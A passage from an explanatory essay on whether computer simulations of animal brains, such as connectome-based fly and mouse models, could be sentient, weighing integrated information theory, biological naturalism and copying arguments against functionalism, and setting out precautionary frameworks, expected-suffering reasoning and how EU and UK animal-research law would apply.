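If each unit instead keeps its own value, the whole network still predicts two bits, but each unit predicts one of them on its own. Cutting the network in half loses no information, so its integrated information is zero. A one-way chain, in which X copies an outside input and Y copies X, also scores zero. IIT measures integrated information at the cut that makes the least difference, and cutting from Y to X makes no difference because Y doesn't affect X.

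The full calculation is much harder than this because it covers causes as well as effects, and researchers have to check every group of units and every way of dividing each group. The number of possibilities grows exponentially, so they can calculate the result exactly only for very small networks, typically three to six units.

Suppose an ordinary computer simulates the swapping network. One memory cell stores X and another stores Y. A processor reads both values, works out the new ones and writes them back, following stored instructions and a clock. The program contains a loop between X and Y, but the memory cells that store them do not act directly on each other. The same hardware needs only different instructions to simulate the network whose units keep their own values.

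In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues made this comparison in full. Their team included Tononi and Christof Koch, another leading proponent of the theory. They applied IIT's measures to a small network and to a basic computer that simulated it perfectly. The computer had a different causal structure, so according to IIT it would not share the network's experience. This conclusion did not depend on what the simulated network was doing. They infer that a digital computer could simulate human behaviour, possibly down to the neurons, without having human experience.

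*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) adds that a computer would probably break up into many parts with little causal structure, whatever software it ran. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) leaves open that a computer might still have some experience, though nothing like a human's. The theory implies that nothing in a computer simulating a mouse would feel the mouse's pain, even if some small circuit had some slight experience unrelated to mice.

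Neuromorphic chips might be different, because engineers build them to resemble nervous systems, in some cases with separate physical circuits that act on one another as neurons do. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of the theory, reports Tononi and Koch's claim that a neuromorphic device with brain-like connections and dynamics would be conscious, while an emulation of the same brain on a conventional computer would not. If so, the same mouse model could feel pain on one machine and nothing on the other, while behaving identically on both. But some neuromorphic chips use one circuit to update many model neurons in turn, and these would probably do little better under the theory than an ordinary computer.

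IIT is therefore consistent with part of the functionalist's story. If silicon chips replaced a mouse's neurons one by one and kept the brain's physical causal structure, the mouse could go on feeling. The mouse would stop feeling only later, when a single processor took over the work of many chips.

IIT fits some facts about brains well. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but does not seem to contribute to experience, and IIT explains this by its modular, mostly one-way wiring. The theory also accounts for the loss of consciousness in deep sleep and seizures, when neurons in the cortex stop influencing one another in the usual way. These facts are evidence that integration matters in brains, but they are much weaker evidence about computers, because in a living brain the physical wiring and the functional organisation change together. A functionalist can say that the cerebellum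 has the wrong functional organisation, which fits the data equally well.

Critics also doubt that Φ measures consciousness at all. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that very simple arrays of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain. In *Giulio Tononi and Me* he compares this to a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice, and says we should replace the thermometer and, if necessary, the theory behind it. Albantakis thinks that any complete theory will attribute consciousness to some surprisingly simple systems, and that adding conditions merely to avoid this would be unscientific. That is reasonable up to a point, but the idea that a simple array could be more conscious than a person is much stranger than the idea that a simple system could be slightly conscious.

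Kanai and Ma's reply seems more relevant to simulated animals. IIT is meant to describe a system from its own point of view, yet the usual argument about computers begins by dividing the machine into hardware elements. Kanai and Ma suggest that the real units might be combinations of hardware variables, perhaps ones that correspond to X and Y. IIT allows units larger than the smallest physical parts, but it has an exclusion rule, under which a system is conscious at only one scale, the one where its causal power is most irreducible. Without this rule, a simulated mouse might be conscious at the scale of its model neurons, regardless of what was true at the scale of the transistors. Kanai and Ma do not claim to have refuted the rule.

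Under IIT, functionally identical systems can differ in experience, so its proponents also have to accept that experience could change without the subject noticing, which Chalmers considers implausible in his switch argument. Critics object to the same feature of IIT in the unfolding argument, which holds that no experiment could test the theory.

Integrated information theory (IIT) offers the most precise reason so far for thinking that an ordinary computer would not have the feelings of the animal it simulates. But nobody can calculate Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, for a computer large enough to simulate even a fly brain, and most of the disagreement is about whether Φ is the right measure of consciousness.

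### Biological naturalism

Searle used the term "biological naturalism" for his view that consciousness is a biological feature of the brain, as digestion is of the stomach. Seth uses the same term for the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He does not assume that life must be carbon-based. He presents his arguments as reasons to doubt functionalism, not as a disproof of it.

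Seth's main argument is that a brain's function can't be separated from its material, as a computer's can. Engineers design computers so that the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine. There was no evolutionary pressure for brains to work this way. *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* cites work by the neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who found that some neurons apparently fire spikes to clear the waste products of their own metabolism. If so, spikes, which modellers usually treat as signals, also help keep the cell alive. Seth concludes that a perfect silicon substitute for a neuron would need a silicon metabolism. Since silicon can't provide one, he thinks Chalmers's replacement argument fails because not even one neuron could be perfectly replaced.

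That conclusion seems too strong. A replacement chip would have to fire when the living neuron would have fired, but it could calculate how much waste the neuron would have produced without producing any. A better example for Seth is nitric oxide, which he takes from the philosopher Rosa Cao. This gas carries signals between neurons and passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement part would have to detect it at an enormous number of points. A simulation of the whole brain would not have to detect real gas, but it would have to calculate the gas's concentration at all those points. Examples like these show that a faithful simulation would need more computation, but not that it is impossible.

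The pseudonymous blogger mvaleadvocate, in *The Boys are Fighting*, replies that if function and material were inseparable, nobody could recognise the same mental functions in people, crows and octopuses, whose brains are built very differently. The comparison shows that some functions survive large changes in a brain's layout, but it doesn't show that they would survive in a computer. As Seth could point out, people, crows and octopuses all have living neurons with metabolisms.

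Seth's positive case is about self-maintenance. A living cell continually rebuilds its own parts and the boundary between it and its surroundings, which biologists call autopoiesis. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars but not itself. Seth connects this to predictive processing, the idea that a brain constantly guesses at the causes of its sensory signals and corrects the guesses when they are wrong. Some guesses are about the outside world. Others are about the body's internal condition and serve mainly to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth thinks that emotions, and the way things feel good or bad, arise from this second kind of guess.

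If he is right, the kind of experience that matters most for the moral status of animals depends on the work of staying alive. An embodied simulation could include part of this work. Its simulated mouse could have a blood-sugar level, grow hungry in the sense that a low level made it look for food, and stop moving if it found none. But the computer would keep running even if the mouse "starved", and nothing the mouse did would help maintain the computer.

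The weak point is the step from saying that self-maintenance matters to saying that it must be real. Seth's account gives a plausible reason why bodily regulation should shape what animals feel, but less reason to think that a system that regulated a simulated body in the same way would feel nothing. Kanai and Ma accept that a simulation would not be conscious if metabolism itself were necessary, but they ask what causal role metabolism plays and why nothing else could play it. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, they may give good reason to doubt that a conventional computer could be conscious, but not to think that consciousness requires life.

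Seth also points out that algorithms have no built-in timing. A program performs the same computation whether a microsecond or a million years passes between two steps, whereas a living brain can't pause. This is a difficulty for slow simulations. Chalmers replies that speed alone is unlikely to change experience, but that does not really answer someone who thinks experience is a continuous physical process. Such a person would also doubt that a full-speed digital simulation feels anything, since it would still run in steps.

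The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith emphasises a different feature, the brain's diffuse, large-scale electrical rhythms, like those that an EEG records from the scalp. In *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?*, a September 2026 interview in Nautilus, he says that people tend to think of a nervous system as just a network, in which cells make other cells fire or stop firing. He agrees that such a network is not hard to program, but he sees growing evidence that the rhythms also affect how brains work. Even a fruit fly's attention seems to be linked to large-scale oscillations in its brain. He suspects that such rhythms are more than a by-product and that they matter for consciousness.

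This is a more specific challenge to today's fly models than Seth's. A model built from point neurons and a connectome usually contains little besides the network. Its neurons may fire in rhythm, but no electric field spreads through the tissue and acts back on them. There is evidence that oscillations help a fly to attend, but nobody has yet shown that they make it conscious.

### Whether more detail would help

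A modeller could respond to this by adding the missing features. The program could track the waste in each cell, the spread of nitric oxide, and the electric field around every neuron, and let each alter the simulated spikes. This leaves open whether the simulation would have these features or only represent them.

If nitric oxide matters because of its effects on neurons, a simulation that reproduces those effects includes everything relevant. A functionalist can accept this. The resulting view, fine-grained functionalism, holds that experience depends on causal organisation that extends far below the level of whole neurons, to chemistry, electric fields and precise timing. Godfrey-Smith and Cao supply much of the evidence that such detail matters. As Seth reports, they argue that replacing living parts with non-living ones would inevitably change the brain's internal workings and the animal's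 behaviour. A fine-grained functionalist would therefore expect a fly simulated with point neurons to lack a fly's feelings. A compartmental model might also lack them if it left out the chemistry between cells, but a much more detailed simulation could have those feelings.

If feeling depends on a physical feature of the brain, simulating that feature in more detail does not bring a simulation closer to feeling anything. A computer can calculate an electric field to any precision without producing a field of that shape, and it can model metabolism without metabolising. Seth allows that an analogue device that copied some of the physics would fall somewhere between a simulation and the real thing. But biological naturalism implies that a program on a digital computer only describes each process added to it.

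*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a position on which consciousness may require the brain's style of computation, whatever the material. In a brain, processes at every scale, from ion channels to whole-brain rhythms, affect one another so strongly that a change at one scale alters the entire computation. A digital computer works in discrete, clocked steps and has separate levels. A detailed simulation could include all the links between scales in its equations, but the computer running it would still be clocked and modular. If only the equations matter, the position is fine-grained functionalism, and such a simulation could meet the requirement. If the hardware itself has to work like a brain, the position is closer to IIT, and the simulation would have to run on a different kind of machine.

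Fine-grained functionalists have one more problem, which is that a digital simulation only approximates continuous processes. Kanai and Ma address this with an assumption of stability. Let d<sub>K</sub> be the distance between two systems' causal organisations and d<sub>Q</sub> the distance between their experiences, supposing that someone could measure both. The assumption is that for some fixed number L,

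d<sub>Q</sub> ≤ L × d<sub>K</sub>.

Suppose that changing a brain's organisation by some amount changes its experience by at most L times that amount. If a simulated mouse's organisation is within a distance ε of a real mouse's, its experience is then within Lε of the real mouse's, so a closer approximation gives a closer match. This conclusion depends entirely on the assumption, which would fail if a tiny physical difference could switch experience off. But living brains are noisy, and no two moments in a mouse's brain are physically identical. If pain survives that much variation, it can't depend on every microscopic detail being exactly right.

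### Copying and resetting

Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, argues that no AI could ever be conscious, however intelligent it appears. Belrose used to research how AI systems work internally, and once assumed that a sufficiently advanced AI could be conscious. The argument is that an organism is a unique individual that organises itself, gains experiences and loses them irreversibly, whereas software runs under the full control of an abstract program that people can copy, reset and repeat as often as they like. Belrose considers this difference fundamental and thinks that only the organism's kind of process can be conscious. The essay is about AI in general, but the argument applies just as well to a simulated animal. Someone can save the state of a simulated mouse, run it for a minute, then restore the saved state and run the same minute again, which nobody can do with a living mouse.

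Aaronson suggested more cautiously in 2013 that a mind that can be copied and rewound may differ morally from one that cannot. This is easier to defend, because two minds can differ morally without differing in what they feel. Destroying the only copy of a simulated mouse would end its life, while deleting one of a thousand identical copies might take away very little. Pausing a simulation may be no worse for the mouse than dreamless sleep.

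Suppose that the simulated mouse feels a minute of severe pain, and a researcher then restores its earlier state. The mouse has no memory of the pain and no lasting damage, but the pain still happened. People think the same about a patient who suffers during an operation and forgets it because of a drug. If the researcher runs the minute again, there is a second episode of pain. Kanai and Ma similarly treat two systems with the same organisation as two instances of the conscious process. They say that branching and pausing raise problems about identity and ethics but give no reason to deny the experience.

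Belrose could reply that this begs the question, because irreversibility is part of consciousness. But restoring a backup does not reverse anything, since the computer has already used electricity and given off heat, and it now enters a new state that resembles an old one. If someone invented a machine that could rebuild a living mouse exactly as it was an hour ago, it would be odd to conclude that mice had never felt anything.

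Belrose also argues that real consciousness comes from a living thing that grew and organised itself, and that a machine built to a design can only have the fake kind. Belrose compares this to a perfect forgery of a banknote, which differs from a genuine note only in its origin. The comparison is not very persuasive for pain, because whether a paw hurts seems to depend on what is happening now rather than on the paw's origin. An emulation is also an awkward case for this argument, since its wiring would come from an animal that did grow and organise itself.

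Belrose also worries that people who accept that AIs have feelings will end up with an argument for replacing humanity with cheap, easily copied digital minds. This is a reason to be careful about what people build and which rights they grant, but it isn't evidence about what software feels.

Even if the copying argument succeeded, it would not cover every artificial brain. Seth describes experiments by Adrian Thompson, who used simulated evolution to design circuits on reconfigurable chips. Some circuits depended on their position relative to the chip's power supply, and others on the temperature of the room, so a copy on another chip could not be relied on to work. Geoffrey Hinton calls computation that is tied to its hardware like this "mortal". Seth uses this idea in a separate argument against functionalism. Keeping a computation exactly copyable requires constant error correction, which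 uses a lot of energy. Brains use very little, so if they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal. This is a reason to doubt that a brain is running a program that could be copied to other hardware. But a functionalist only needs the brain to have an organisation that a program can reproduce, even if the brain isn't running a program itself.

### What each argument excludes

| Argument | Simulations it excludes | Artificial systems that might still feel |
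|---|---|---|
| Searle's storm | All simulations that only run as programs, at any level of detail | Machines with the brain's relevant causal powers |
| IIT | All simulations on conventional computers, at any level of detail | Hardware with a brain-like physical causal structure |
| Biological naturalism, in Seth's version | All simulations on digital computers | Artificial systems that are in some real sense alive |
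| Large-scale rhythms | Models without the rhythms, or all digital simulations if the field must be physical | Systems that produce the rhythms in the required form |
| Fine-grained functionalism | Models that omit relevant processes inside and between cells | Sufficiently detailed simulations on any computer |
| Copying, in Belrose's version | All programs that people can copy and reset | Self-organising systems that nobody can copy or reset |

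These arguments rest on conflicting views of what consciousness needs, so their support can't simply be added together. IIT allows that a silicon brain with the right structure would feel, while Seth would probably doubt that it felt anything unless it were also alive. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* notes, the properties that matter in IIT are neither computational nor distinctively biological. Someone unsure which view is right has to divide their confidence among these views and functionalism.

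How they divide it determines how much a better model should change their mind. With the illustrative chances used earlier (30%, 10% and 50% for premises 1, 2 and 3), the chance that the simulated animal feels is 1.5%. Perfecting the model would raise the chance of premise 2 to 100% and the total to 15%. More detail could not raise the total further, but different hardware might. If IIT accounted for 20 of the 50 percentage points of doubt about premise 3, running the same perfect model on neuromorphic hardware with the right causal structure would raise the total to 21%.

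## The view that a real possibility of sentience calls for precaution

Someone who finds both the functionalist and the sceptic partly convincing will think there is some chance, often a low one, that the simulated mouse is sentient. They still have to decide whether to burn its paw. Several writers have tried to say what people should do without first settling premise 3, the claim about computers. They agree that doubt about sentience doesn't make every treatment acceptable, but disagree about how small a chance should count and how much people should give up because of it.

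### Sandberg's principle for virtual animals

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, used to run neural network simulations. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he recalls switching off his computer one evening, realising that he was also deleting a network, and wondering whether he was killing something. He decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he was squashing as he walked across the floor, but that a sufficiently complex network might be worth caring about.

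In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed a rule he calls a principle of analogy. People should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (as quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it correspondingly. By this rule, if it is cruel to pinch a living mouse's tail, it is cruel to pinch an emulated mouse's tail. In an article on MacSurfer, he imagines reaching into a simulated cage with virtual reality gloves to pinch the mouse's tail.

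Sandberg expects that people will never agree on whether software can suffer, and sees no easy way to prove it. He doesn't claim that the emulated mouse feels the pinch, but under his principle people should act as if premises 2 and 3 were true, so that the emulation has whatever sentience the animal has. The principle doesn't cover premise 1, whether the animal is sentient. An emulated fly would therefore get the treatment that people think a living fly deserves, which at present is very little.

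He suggests either giving the animals virtual painkillers or leaving the pain systems out of the simulation. A drug such as morphine binds to receptors on certain neurons and makes them less likely to transmit pain signals. A detailed model that included those receptors could calculate the drug's effect. A point neuron has no receptors, so a programmer would have to reduce the activity of the relevant cells directly. That could work better than a drug, because it has no side effects and never wears off. But the programmer has to know which cells are relevant. For example, silencing the cells that detect a burn would prevent the pain of a burnt paw but would not affect hunger or fear.

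Leaving the pain systems out is more thorough, but it changes the animal. A mouse that feels no pain doesn't keep weight off an injured leg or avoid the place where it was hurt, so a model without pain would poorly predict a normal mouse's behaviour in those situations. This may hardly matter in a study of vision, but it would defeat the purpose of a study of painkillers, and pain research is one of the fields where replacing living animals would do the most good.

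Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that Sandberg told a congress in New York that scientists should work to give virtual animals a high quality of life, as well as spare them pain. The article adds that a brain needs a body and an environment to work properly, and that existing virtual worlds might be too boring. A modeller who takes this seriously has to build a body and a stimulating environment as well as a brain.

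The principle is hardest to apply to models that are not faithful. A faithful emulation of a mouse can be compared with a real mouse, but a failed emulation, or a network with a mouse's wiring and little else, does not correspond to any animal that people know how to treat. Sandberg has worried about Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild, a model that had only 21 neurons in each brain region but connected many regions into a fairly complex network. He thought it was in some ways more meaningful as an organism than models with millions of neurons. It is unclear how to treat such a model by analogy, since nobody thinks it should have the rights of a child.

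The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sees failed attempts as the main danger. In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, he compares the first conscious machines to infants deliberately created with cognitive and emotional deficits. The machines would suffer from their deficits, and nobody on an ethics committee would represent them. Metzinger wants a moratorium on research that knowingly risks creating artificial sentience. Sandberg's principle is more permissive, because it allows people to treat an emulated mouse in any way they may treat a real one.

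### Birch's framework

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, also wants people to err on the side of caution, but he complains that this slogan can mean anything from a tiny gesture to a complete change in how people live. His book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) replaces it with two questions.

The first question is whether a being is a "sentience candidate". To qualify, there must be evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore when making policy. The evidence must also be rich enough for people to identify what might harm the being and to design precautions. The second question is which precautions are proportionate. Birch considers a precaution proportionate if it is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than reasonably necessary, and consistent with how people handle comparable risks.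 He wants citizens' assemblies, rather than scientists alone, to make these judgements, because they involve values as well as evidence.

The condition about evidence rules out precautions based on worry alone. People who propose a precaution need some reason to think it would help. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Birch imagines someone who says that antibacterial soap causes bacteria unbearable pain on Tuesdays but none on Wednesdays. No theory of sentience conclusively refutes this person, but they are unreasonable because they have no evidence that favours one day over the other.

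Birch's best evidence for caution comes from medicine. In 1994 an expert task force stated confidently that patients in a vegetative state could not feel pain, because the parts of the cortex that pain depended on were inactive. One patient, Kate Bainbridge, later recovered and wrote about needing pain relief and explanations and getting neither. Adrian Owen's group then asked other patients to imagine playing tennis for "yes" and finding their way around a house for "no", and brain scans showed that some of them were answering. Specialists who reviewed such diagnoses estimated that about 40% were wrong.

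These cases show that experts can be badly wrong about sentience and that their mistakes can hurt someone. They are less useful for judging how likely a simulation is to feel anything. Everyone agreed that human brains like the patients' can produce experience when they are working normally, but there is no such agreement about computers.

Birch thinks intelligence is a distraction when considering simulated animals. An emulated insect brain would do worse than a chatbot on every test, yet it might recreate more of the brain dynamics that matter for sentience. He mentions OpenWorm, a project to simulate the nervous system of *C. elegans*, and says that if such work had kept pace with the mapping of brains, there might now be an "OpenDrosophila", which "really would be something." He said this about two years before people began connecting fly connectomes to video games.

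Birch doesn't think a worm emulation would be sentient merely because it behaved like a worm. He points out that even living nematodes have sleep/wake cycles, which scientists are right not to treat as evidence of feeling. He does regard bees as sentience candidates, and he thinks an emulation of any candidate may be one too, because functionalism is a serious possibility. But he considers the emulation less likely to be sentient than the living animal, whereas Sandberg's principle treats the two alike.

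The difference matters when precautions mean giving up some benefit. Suppose an experiment on living mice would be barely acceptable because its expected medical benefit slightly outweighs their suffering. Sandberg's principle permits the same experiment on emulated mice but nothing worse, while Birch's framework might permit a somewhat worse one because there is a smaller chance that anyone suffers. Birch seems right about this, although a simple rule of equal treatment stops researchers who are keen to do an experiment from justifying it by understating the chance of suffering.

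Birch takes Metzinger's moratorium seriously but sees a problem with the word "knowingly". Few researchers believe they are about to create sentience, so on a strict reading the ban would cover almost nobody. If it covered anyone who was careless about the risk, it would cover a large part of the AI industry. Birch says he wants more brain emulation and thinks outlawing it would be a mistake.

### How small a chance should count

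Long, Sebo and colleagues address the same question for AI systems in general in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024). They argue that some systems have a realistic chance of soon being conscious or having other features that give them moral status. They think this chance is enough reason for companies to acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems and prepare policies for treating them well. Companies can take these steps without believing that a system is probably sentient.

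In an earlier paper, Sebo and Long suggested that a chance of one in a thousand is high enough to deserve some moral consideration. The illustrative figure of 1.5% for a simulated animal would pass this test easily. One way to see why such a chance might matter is to calculate the expected amount of suffering:

expected suffering = p × N × s

The expected harm from running a model is p × N × s, where p is the chance that the model feels anything, N is the number of times people run it, and s is how bad each run is if the model does feel. With p = 1.5% and N = 1,000, the expected harm is the same as for 15 runs of a model that certainly feels.

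However, if the thousand runs all use the same program on the same kind of computer, either all of them cause suffering or none do. There is a 1.5% chance of a thousand episodes of suffering and a 98.5% chance of none. Someone who considers only the expected amount of suffering would treat this as equivalent to 15 certain episodes. Many people would not, but they might disagree about which is worse.

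The formula also gives strange results when p is tiny and N is huge. A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of feeling pain, run a trillion times, has the same expected suffering as a thousand episodes of pain that are certain to occur. Since computers run simple programs trillions of times, almost any software could count as an emergency. A threshold such as one in a thousand avoids this by ignoring smaller chances.

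But a threshold also has an odd consequence. Suppose ten thousand laboratories each build a different brain model, and each model has an independent one-in-ten-thousand chance of being sentient. Each chance is below the threshold, so every laboratory may ignore it. Yet there is about a 63% chance that at least one of the models is sentient. So even if individual laboratories may ignore such small chances, a regulator overseeing the whole field should not.

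Birch avoids these problems by not giving a number. This is sensible because nobody can say whether a given fly model has a one in a hundred or a one in a million chance of being sentient. However, it leaves people able to argue indefinitely about what counts as "realistic".

Precautions that cost almost nothing are less disputed. In *The Interests of Digital Minds*, Bostrom (2018) describes two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas when one hears what might be knocking. He isn't certain, so the other tells him to start fumigating. Bostrom thinks this would be reckless. He argues that people who are unsure whether a digital mind is sentient should likewise take some easy and inexpensive precautions.

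The knocking gives the exterminators a better reason to stop than most modellers have, because people are often in buildings and knocking is a noise they make. When a simulated fly recoils from an attack, a programmer may have added the recoil to the model, in which case it is hardly evidence that the fly is sentient. The comparison is stronger for an emulation whose makers did not add the recoil and cannot easily explain it without the animal's own mechanisms.

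### What could harm a simulated animal

If a simulated animal can feel, people could hurt it in most of the ways they hurt living animals, and in some new ones. An experimenter can set the activity of its pain cells directly, without injuring it. In a living mouse, severe pain usually comes with damage that eventually kills the animal, and its nervous system may adapt to a constant signal. A programmer could keep the simulated cells at their maximum for as long as the computer ran and leave out any mechanism that would dull the pain. A coding error could have the same effect, and it might go unnoticed if the model had no body and so couldn't struggle.

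Lacking a body could itself harm a simulated animal. The experience might be terrifying or like sleep, depending on what the brain does without input. A badly built body could be worse than none, because it might send signals that the brain would normally receive only from an injury.

Researchers can also restore a saved state and give the same simulated mouse the same shock ten thousand times, and the mouse will meet it each time as if it were the first. A living mouse would learn to expect the shock, become ill or die, which limits how much it can suffer. The simulated mouse has no such limit, but it also carries no fear from one trial to the next, so each trial may be less bad than the later trials in a long series with a living mouse.

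Copying increases the numbers most. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a review of the field, lists mass creation among the main ethical concerns. It cites Metzinger's phrase "suffering explosion" for what might follow if people created many conscious machines and could not tell whether they suffered. Philosophers disagree about whether two identical runs of a simulation contain two experiences or one. If they contain one, a thousand identical runs are no worse than a single run. This is hard to accept, because it implies that torturing a mouse would add no suffering if an exact duplicate were already in the same pain elsewhere. In practice most copies would diverge anyway, since researchers usually want to vary something between runs.

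The most detailed models now run too slowly to suffer much in a day, even if they can suffer. A simulation that takes 100 seconds to compute one second of a mouse's brain activity covers about 14 minutes of that activity a day. Even if the simulated mouse were in pain throughout, it would experience far less pain in a day than a living mouse with an untreated injury. Simple models that run quickly on cheap hardware don't have this limit, but they are also much less likely to feel anything.

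Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, thinks there would be a problem even if the makers of emulations knew how to prevent all of this. An emulation is extremely vulnerable because its makers are free to withhold things that it needs and only they can provide. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, notes that anybody with access to the computer can erase or change the emulation, or copy it without leaving a trace. Chomanski concludes that whether people may create emulated cats and dogs depends mostly on how others can be expected to treat them. The real world is somewhere between one where everyone is just, in which creating them would clearly be fine, and one of sadists, in which it would clearly be wrong. He therefore thinks that the rules and incentives for people who handle emulations matter more than anyone's good intentions.

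### Pausing and deleting

Simulating an animal also raises the question of whether it is wrong to switch it off. Sandberg says that death is usually bad for several connected reasons. It may involve suffering, and it permanently ends the animal's experience and identity. An emulation can stop running without all of these happening. Pausing it ends nothing permanently, and if it crashes and is restored from a backup, it loses only its memories since the backup. Sandberg calls this loss a "partial death" that doesn't seem as bad.

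Deleting the last copy of a mouse is closer to ordinary killing. A mouse probably has no long-term plans that death would frustrate, so on some views a painless death does not harm it. On other views, death harms an animal by depriving it of good experiences it would have had. Deleting a happy simulated mouse would then harm it, though perhaps less than death would harm a person with the same number of good years ahead. Some philosophers discount the loss further because a mouse has only weak mental links to its own future. If the mouse's future would have been mostly pain, deleting it would be a kindness on nearly all of these views.

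On the first view, pausing a simulation is harmless. On the second, it is harmless if someone later resumes the simulation and equivalent to deletion if nobody does. Archiving a simulated mouse and forgetting about it is therefore better for the mouse than deleting it only because someone might run it again.

Sandberg's principle makes this easier for mice than for people. He points out that if it is wrong to end the life of a brain-damaged person, it is also wrong to switch off a damaged human emulation, so a project might accumulate "patients" that it could neither cure nor delete. Laboratories routinely kill suffering mice, and by analogy they may delete a mouse emulation that has gone wrong. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson hopes that facts about copying could support a workable moral code for emulations without deciding whether they are conscious. That might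 work for deletion, but it doesn't work for pain, because a burn harms an emulated mouse only if the mouse feels it.

### What animal-research law covers

The European Union's Directive 2010/63 protects live non-human vertebrates and live cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid. It also covers larvae once they can feed independently and foetal mammals from the last third of their development. A scientific use of such an animal counts as a "procedure" if it may cause at least as much pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm as the skilled insertion of a needle. Before a project can be authorised, someone must weigh the likely harm to the animals against the expected benefit.

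The British law, the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, has almost the same scope. Bostrom writes that it requires separate licences for the project, each person who carries out the procedures, and the establishment. Researchers must also follow the Three Rs: replace animals with other methods where possible, reduce the number of animals used, and refine procedures to cause less suffering.

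A simulated mouse is almost certainly not protected under either law, because both cover only "live" or "living" animals. Under the British Act, an animal counts as living until its circulation permanently stops or its brain is completely destroyed, and a simulation has no circulation in this sense. Ministers can extend the Act to more invertebrates without new legislation, but only to real animals, so protecting simulations would probably require Parliament to change the law. Both laws encourage simulation, since a computer model that makes an experiment on living animals unnecessary is a form of replacement.

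A living fruit fly or *C. elegans* has no protection under these laws either. If legislators followed Sandberg's principle and gave each emulation the protection of its original, a project with an emulated mouse would need a licence, but an emulated fly would have no protection. An emulated zebrafish larva would be protected only once it could feed itself, which makes little sense for a simulation that doesn't need to eat. Cephalopods are a more encouraging precedent. The directive covers them because of scientific evidence that they can suffer, so legislators can extend protection to animals very unlike mammals on the basis of evidence. Nobody has comparable evidence about a simulation, and it isn't clear what such evidence would be.

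Bostrom suggests that something like the Three Rs could guide research on some digital creatures. For a simulated mouse, replacement might mean using a simpler model that was less likely to feel, reduction might mean fewer runs or copies, and refinement would include Sandberg's virtual painkillers. Birch proposes that review boards consider research on brain organoids (small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue) alongside animal experiments, and ask both whether organoids could replace more animals and whether the organoid research is going too far. The same arrangement would suit simulations, since one board would then have to compare the risks directly.

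Chomanski doubts that extending animal law would achieve much. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and critics say the authorities under-enforce it for the animals it does cover. He would rather let people sue on behalf of abused emulations and keep some of the damages. He admits that they would then profit from abuse. They would also have to convince a court that a computer program had been hurt, and an emulated dog, unlike an emulated person, could not testify.

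### The cost of too much caution

The main argument against restricting animal simulations is that they might spare living animals. In the Harvard Political Review article *Minds that May Matter*, Stephen Larson of OpenWorm said that researchers could control virtual experiments precisely and study thousands of virtual animals instead of dozens of real ones. Birch makes the same point about emulation. He thinks it would be inconsistent to stop research for fear of creating sentience when the alternative is experimenting on animals that clearly have it.

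This argument is strong, but we can use Larson's numbers to see how it could fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a mouse model captures what makes mice sentient, and a 50% chance that computers can realise it. If living mice feel pain, the simulated ones then have a 5% chance of feeling it, so 20 simulated mice have the same expected suffering as one living mouse. Replacing 50 living mice with 1,000 simulated ones would leave the expected suffering unchanged, and replacing them with 5,000 would multiply it by five. Doubts about whether living mice feel pain do not affect this comparison, because they apply equally to the simulated ones. For a crude model, 5% is far too high, and simulation would clearly cause less expected suffering. If the model were very good, researchers would have to use virtual painkillers or limit the number of simulated mice.

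The argument also assumes that simulations replace living animals. *Flagship Afterthoughts*, a critique of the European Union's Human Brain Project, says that virtual experiments cannot replace animal experiments, although people present them to the public as if they could. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg acknowledges that scientists will probably have to test on living animals to develop accurate simulations. For now, animal simulation may therefore use animals instead of sparing them. That weakens the case for a general exemption, though it is not evidence that the simulations suffer.

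Concern for simulated animals also competes with concern for living ones. Birch says he worries less about artificial sentience through simulated evolution than about organoids, and less about organoids than about the trillions or more of animals that are clear sentience candidates and that people already treat horribly. People can care about both simulated and living animals, but ethics boards have limited time, and a board that examined every connectome download would have less time for mice.

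### The flies of September 2026

The fly demonstrations are a good test of all this, because many people could react to them before any institution offered guidance. Mineault denied that virtual fly brains are conscious and wrote that there is no fly "Torment Nexus", a term from an internet joke about machines of torture. He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine did not complete a loop from sensation to movement. The developer of one, in which a fly model appears to play the game Beat Saber, said that the model had learned a single track and could not play others.

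Mineault's flat denial goes further than his technical evidence supports. A model could fail to play a game and still feel something, and he gives no theory of consciousness that rules this out. But people worried because the fly seemed to see the game and respond to it, and his evidence greatly weakens that reason. If the program around the connectome produces most of the behavior, the fly's apparent skill is very weak evidence about the connectome.

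Birch's condition about evidence leads to a similar conclusion. The Doom program's "punishment" pulse imitates a signal that teaches living flies to avoid things, which gives some reason to suspect that it would be unpleasant if the model could feel anything. The reason is weak, because the model has almost none of the chemistry through which dopamine affects a living fly. Nobody has any evidence that a fly model would be better off in the virtual heaven of meadows and fruit trees than in Doom, so building the heaven seems arbitrary as a precaution. The Doom fly doesn't seem to be a sentience candidate in Birch's sense.

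Anyone still worried could leave out the pulse, which would at most make the fly worse at the game. Demanding that people delete their fly models would be harder to defend. It would fail Birch's test of consistency, since the same people may swat living flies, which are much more likely to feel something.

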